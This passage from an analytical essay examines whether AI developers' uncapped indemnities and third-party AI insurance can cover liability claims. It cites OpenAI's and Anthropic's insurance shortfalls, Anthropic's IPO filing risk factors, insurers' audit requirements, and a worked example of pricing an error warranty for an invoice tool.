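An indemnity without a cap is still limited by what the developer can pay when a claim arrives. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, because insurers would not fully cover them. OpenAI had arranged cover for new AI risks through the broker Aon. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), some people put this cover at up to $300 million and another said it was much lower, but all agreed that it was far too small for the claims OpenAI faced.

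At $300 million, the insurance would cover 75 judgments of $4 million each. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI was also considering setting aside part of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors. One possibility was a "captive", an insurance company that OpenAI would own (Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*). A captive would separate some money from OpenAI's other spending but would not transfer the risk to anyone else.

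Anthropic was already using its own money towards its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's IPO filing a year later confirmed that insurance had not paid for the whole settlement. Anthropic also tells investors about its uncapped indemnities in that filing.

Anthropic also warned that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It said even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (quoted by Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning supports the view that developers have reasons other than ordinary error rates to avoid unlimited promises about what agents do. It is not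 an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, because companies selling shares have a strong legal incentive to list everything that could go wrong.

For the copyright indemnity, Anthropic's own money matters more than its insurance. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would pay for more than 32,000 judgments of $4 million, and the settlement with authors was about 1% of it. A publisher that lost a copyright case today could be fairly confident that Anthropic could pay.

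The publisher should be less confident about a claim made fifteen years from now. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Anthropic expects to meet these mostly from future sales, but if sales fell badly short, a customer with an indemnity would probably have to wait with other creditors to be paid. A court ruling that led to thousands of claims against customers would probably also lead to claims against Anthropic itself, so the indemnity would be least reliable when customers most needed it.

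Much of the insurers' reluctance came from a wrongful-death case and litigation already under way over training data. An insurer would avoid covering an existing lawsuit whatever it thought of the model, so the reluctance does not show that insurers expected the output indemnities to be expensive. Developers also have more reason to prevent claims when they pay for them themselves.

### Requirements and results

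On paper, insurers have many requirements. Armilla reviews each system, AIUC audits agents against its standard, and Cowbell considers how a business controls its AI. Kvist says insurers can often require a company to take certain steps. These requirements are more direct than anything in the developers' indemnities, except Microsoft's list of required mitigations, because an insurer can refuse cover or raise the price before anything goes wrong.

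There is much less evidence that any of this has made AI systems safer. Kvist points to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company, product-testing laboratories and car insurers' crash tests. These precedents are reasonable, but they concern products whose failures engineers could reproduce and whose claims insurers could count over decades. Neither Goldman's article on AIUC nor Bacudo's on Cowbell gives failure rates from before and after a company bought insurance.

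The customers quoted on Armilla's page mostly describe other benefits. The head of Private AI, which sells software that removes personal details from data, describes a sales benefit, saying a warranty on the software's accuracy helped "accelerate discussions with large enterprises". TELUS, a telecommunications company, says an evaluation improved its confidence in the quality and safety of an AI support tool. That could be because the tool improved or just because the results were reassuring. Armilla also chose which customers to quote.

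To test whether an insurer's requirements reduce errors, a study could follow companies that applied for cover, record what the insurer asked each of them to fix, and measure their systems' errors before and after the work. Comparing insured and uninsured companies would not answer the question, because Chaucer turns away the systems it considers worst, so insured chatbots would make fewer mistakes on average even if no company had changed anything.

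Some requirements may also address the wrong problem. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally, whose company sells evidence on AI risks to insurers, benefits if they believe this, and the figure depends on which incidents one counts. But passwords and firewalls plausibly do little about a bookkeeping agent that has the wrong tax rates. An insurer that copied its questions from a cyber policy could impose a lot of work without preventing many errors.

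Insurance could also increase total harm. Armilla's chief executive said that its product could encourage more companies to adopt AI, and an insured company might stop having a person approve each payment. Cowbell asks how much authority a business gives its AI, so it could charge more when no person approves payments. It has not announced its prices, so it is unclear whether they will be high enough to discourage the practice.

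### Pricing a single use

An insurer can probably price the risk of errors in a single deployment if the task is narrow. At $5 per wrong total and a 0.8% error rate, the invoice tool's warranty would cost the seller $40,000 a year on a million totals. If a bad update raised the error rate to 3%, the cost would rise to $150,000. The seller could cover the predictable $40,000 itself and insure the extra $110,000. If the chance of such a jump were 5% a year, the insurer would pay out an average of $5,500 a year, and would charge that plus its expenses and profit.

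MKIII's insured warranty suggests that insurers already do something like this for at least one loan model. Armilla's and Cowbell's policies show that some insurers will cover errors by chatbots and agents, within limits, but they don't show that the insurers have set the right price. It may take years of claims to find that out, and an insurer that has charged too little will probably respond by excluding more.

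None of this would let OpenAI cover everyone who uses its models, because it would be promising to pay unknown losses from millions of different uses. Even for the invoice tool, the hardest number to estimate is the 5% chance of a bad update. The model's developer may be best placed to reduce that chance, by testing updates more carefully or letting the seller keep the version it has tested. By George Priest's reasoning, the developer should then bear that part of the risk, even if the seller and its insurer bear the rest.
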